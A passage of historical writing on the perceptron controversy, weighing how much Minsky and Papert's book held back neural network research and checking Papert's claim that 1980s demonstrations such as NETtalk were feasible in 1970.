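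Still, Grossberg and James Anderson continued the research in the United States, as did Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw in Europe, and Amari and Fukushima in Japan. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council in 1973, he treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas. Research on pattern recognition also continued in engineering departments, whose members often did not think of themselves as AI researchers.

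The decline was deepest in American AI laboratories. Minsky and Papert had the most influence there, but symbolic AI also had most of its money, computers and successes there. Newell thought that symbolic AI had essentially become a separate field by 1965. It might well have dominated those laboratories in the 1970s even without the book, so the book's contribution to the decline is very hard to isolate.

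Olazaran goes further, arguing that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies, including ARPA and the digital computer, and that the winners' version then became the "popular history". He belongs to a school of sociology that holds that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, because superiority is what the two sides are arguing about. He is right that nothing in the theorems required anyone to give up on multilayer networks. But his own interviews suggest a simpler explanation for why Widrow's and Rosen's groups moved to other work in the 1960s. They had spent years on a problem they could not solve, and they left for projects on which they could make progress.

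The popular history has since shifted to treating the neural network researchers as the winners, and in the Snow White version Minsky and Papert are the villains. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) devoted a book, *perceptron*, to Rosenblatt's machine.

Papert insisted that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", which would mean that slow computers had not held the field back. His claim is roughly true of NETtalk, which had about 18,000 weights and was trained with about 50 passes through some 5,000 letters. At six arithmetic operations per weight for each letter, the training took about 30 billion operations. A large computer of 1970 could do around a million per second, so it would have needed about eight hours.

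In 1970, researchers lacked a practical method for training hidden layers, and too few people thought it worth looking for one. Werbos had such a method within a few years but found little interest in it. If *Perceptrons* delayed anything, it was probably the reception of work like his. Nobody has shown how long any delay lasted, or that a less critical book would have made much difference.
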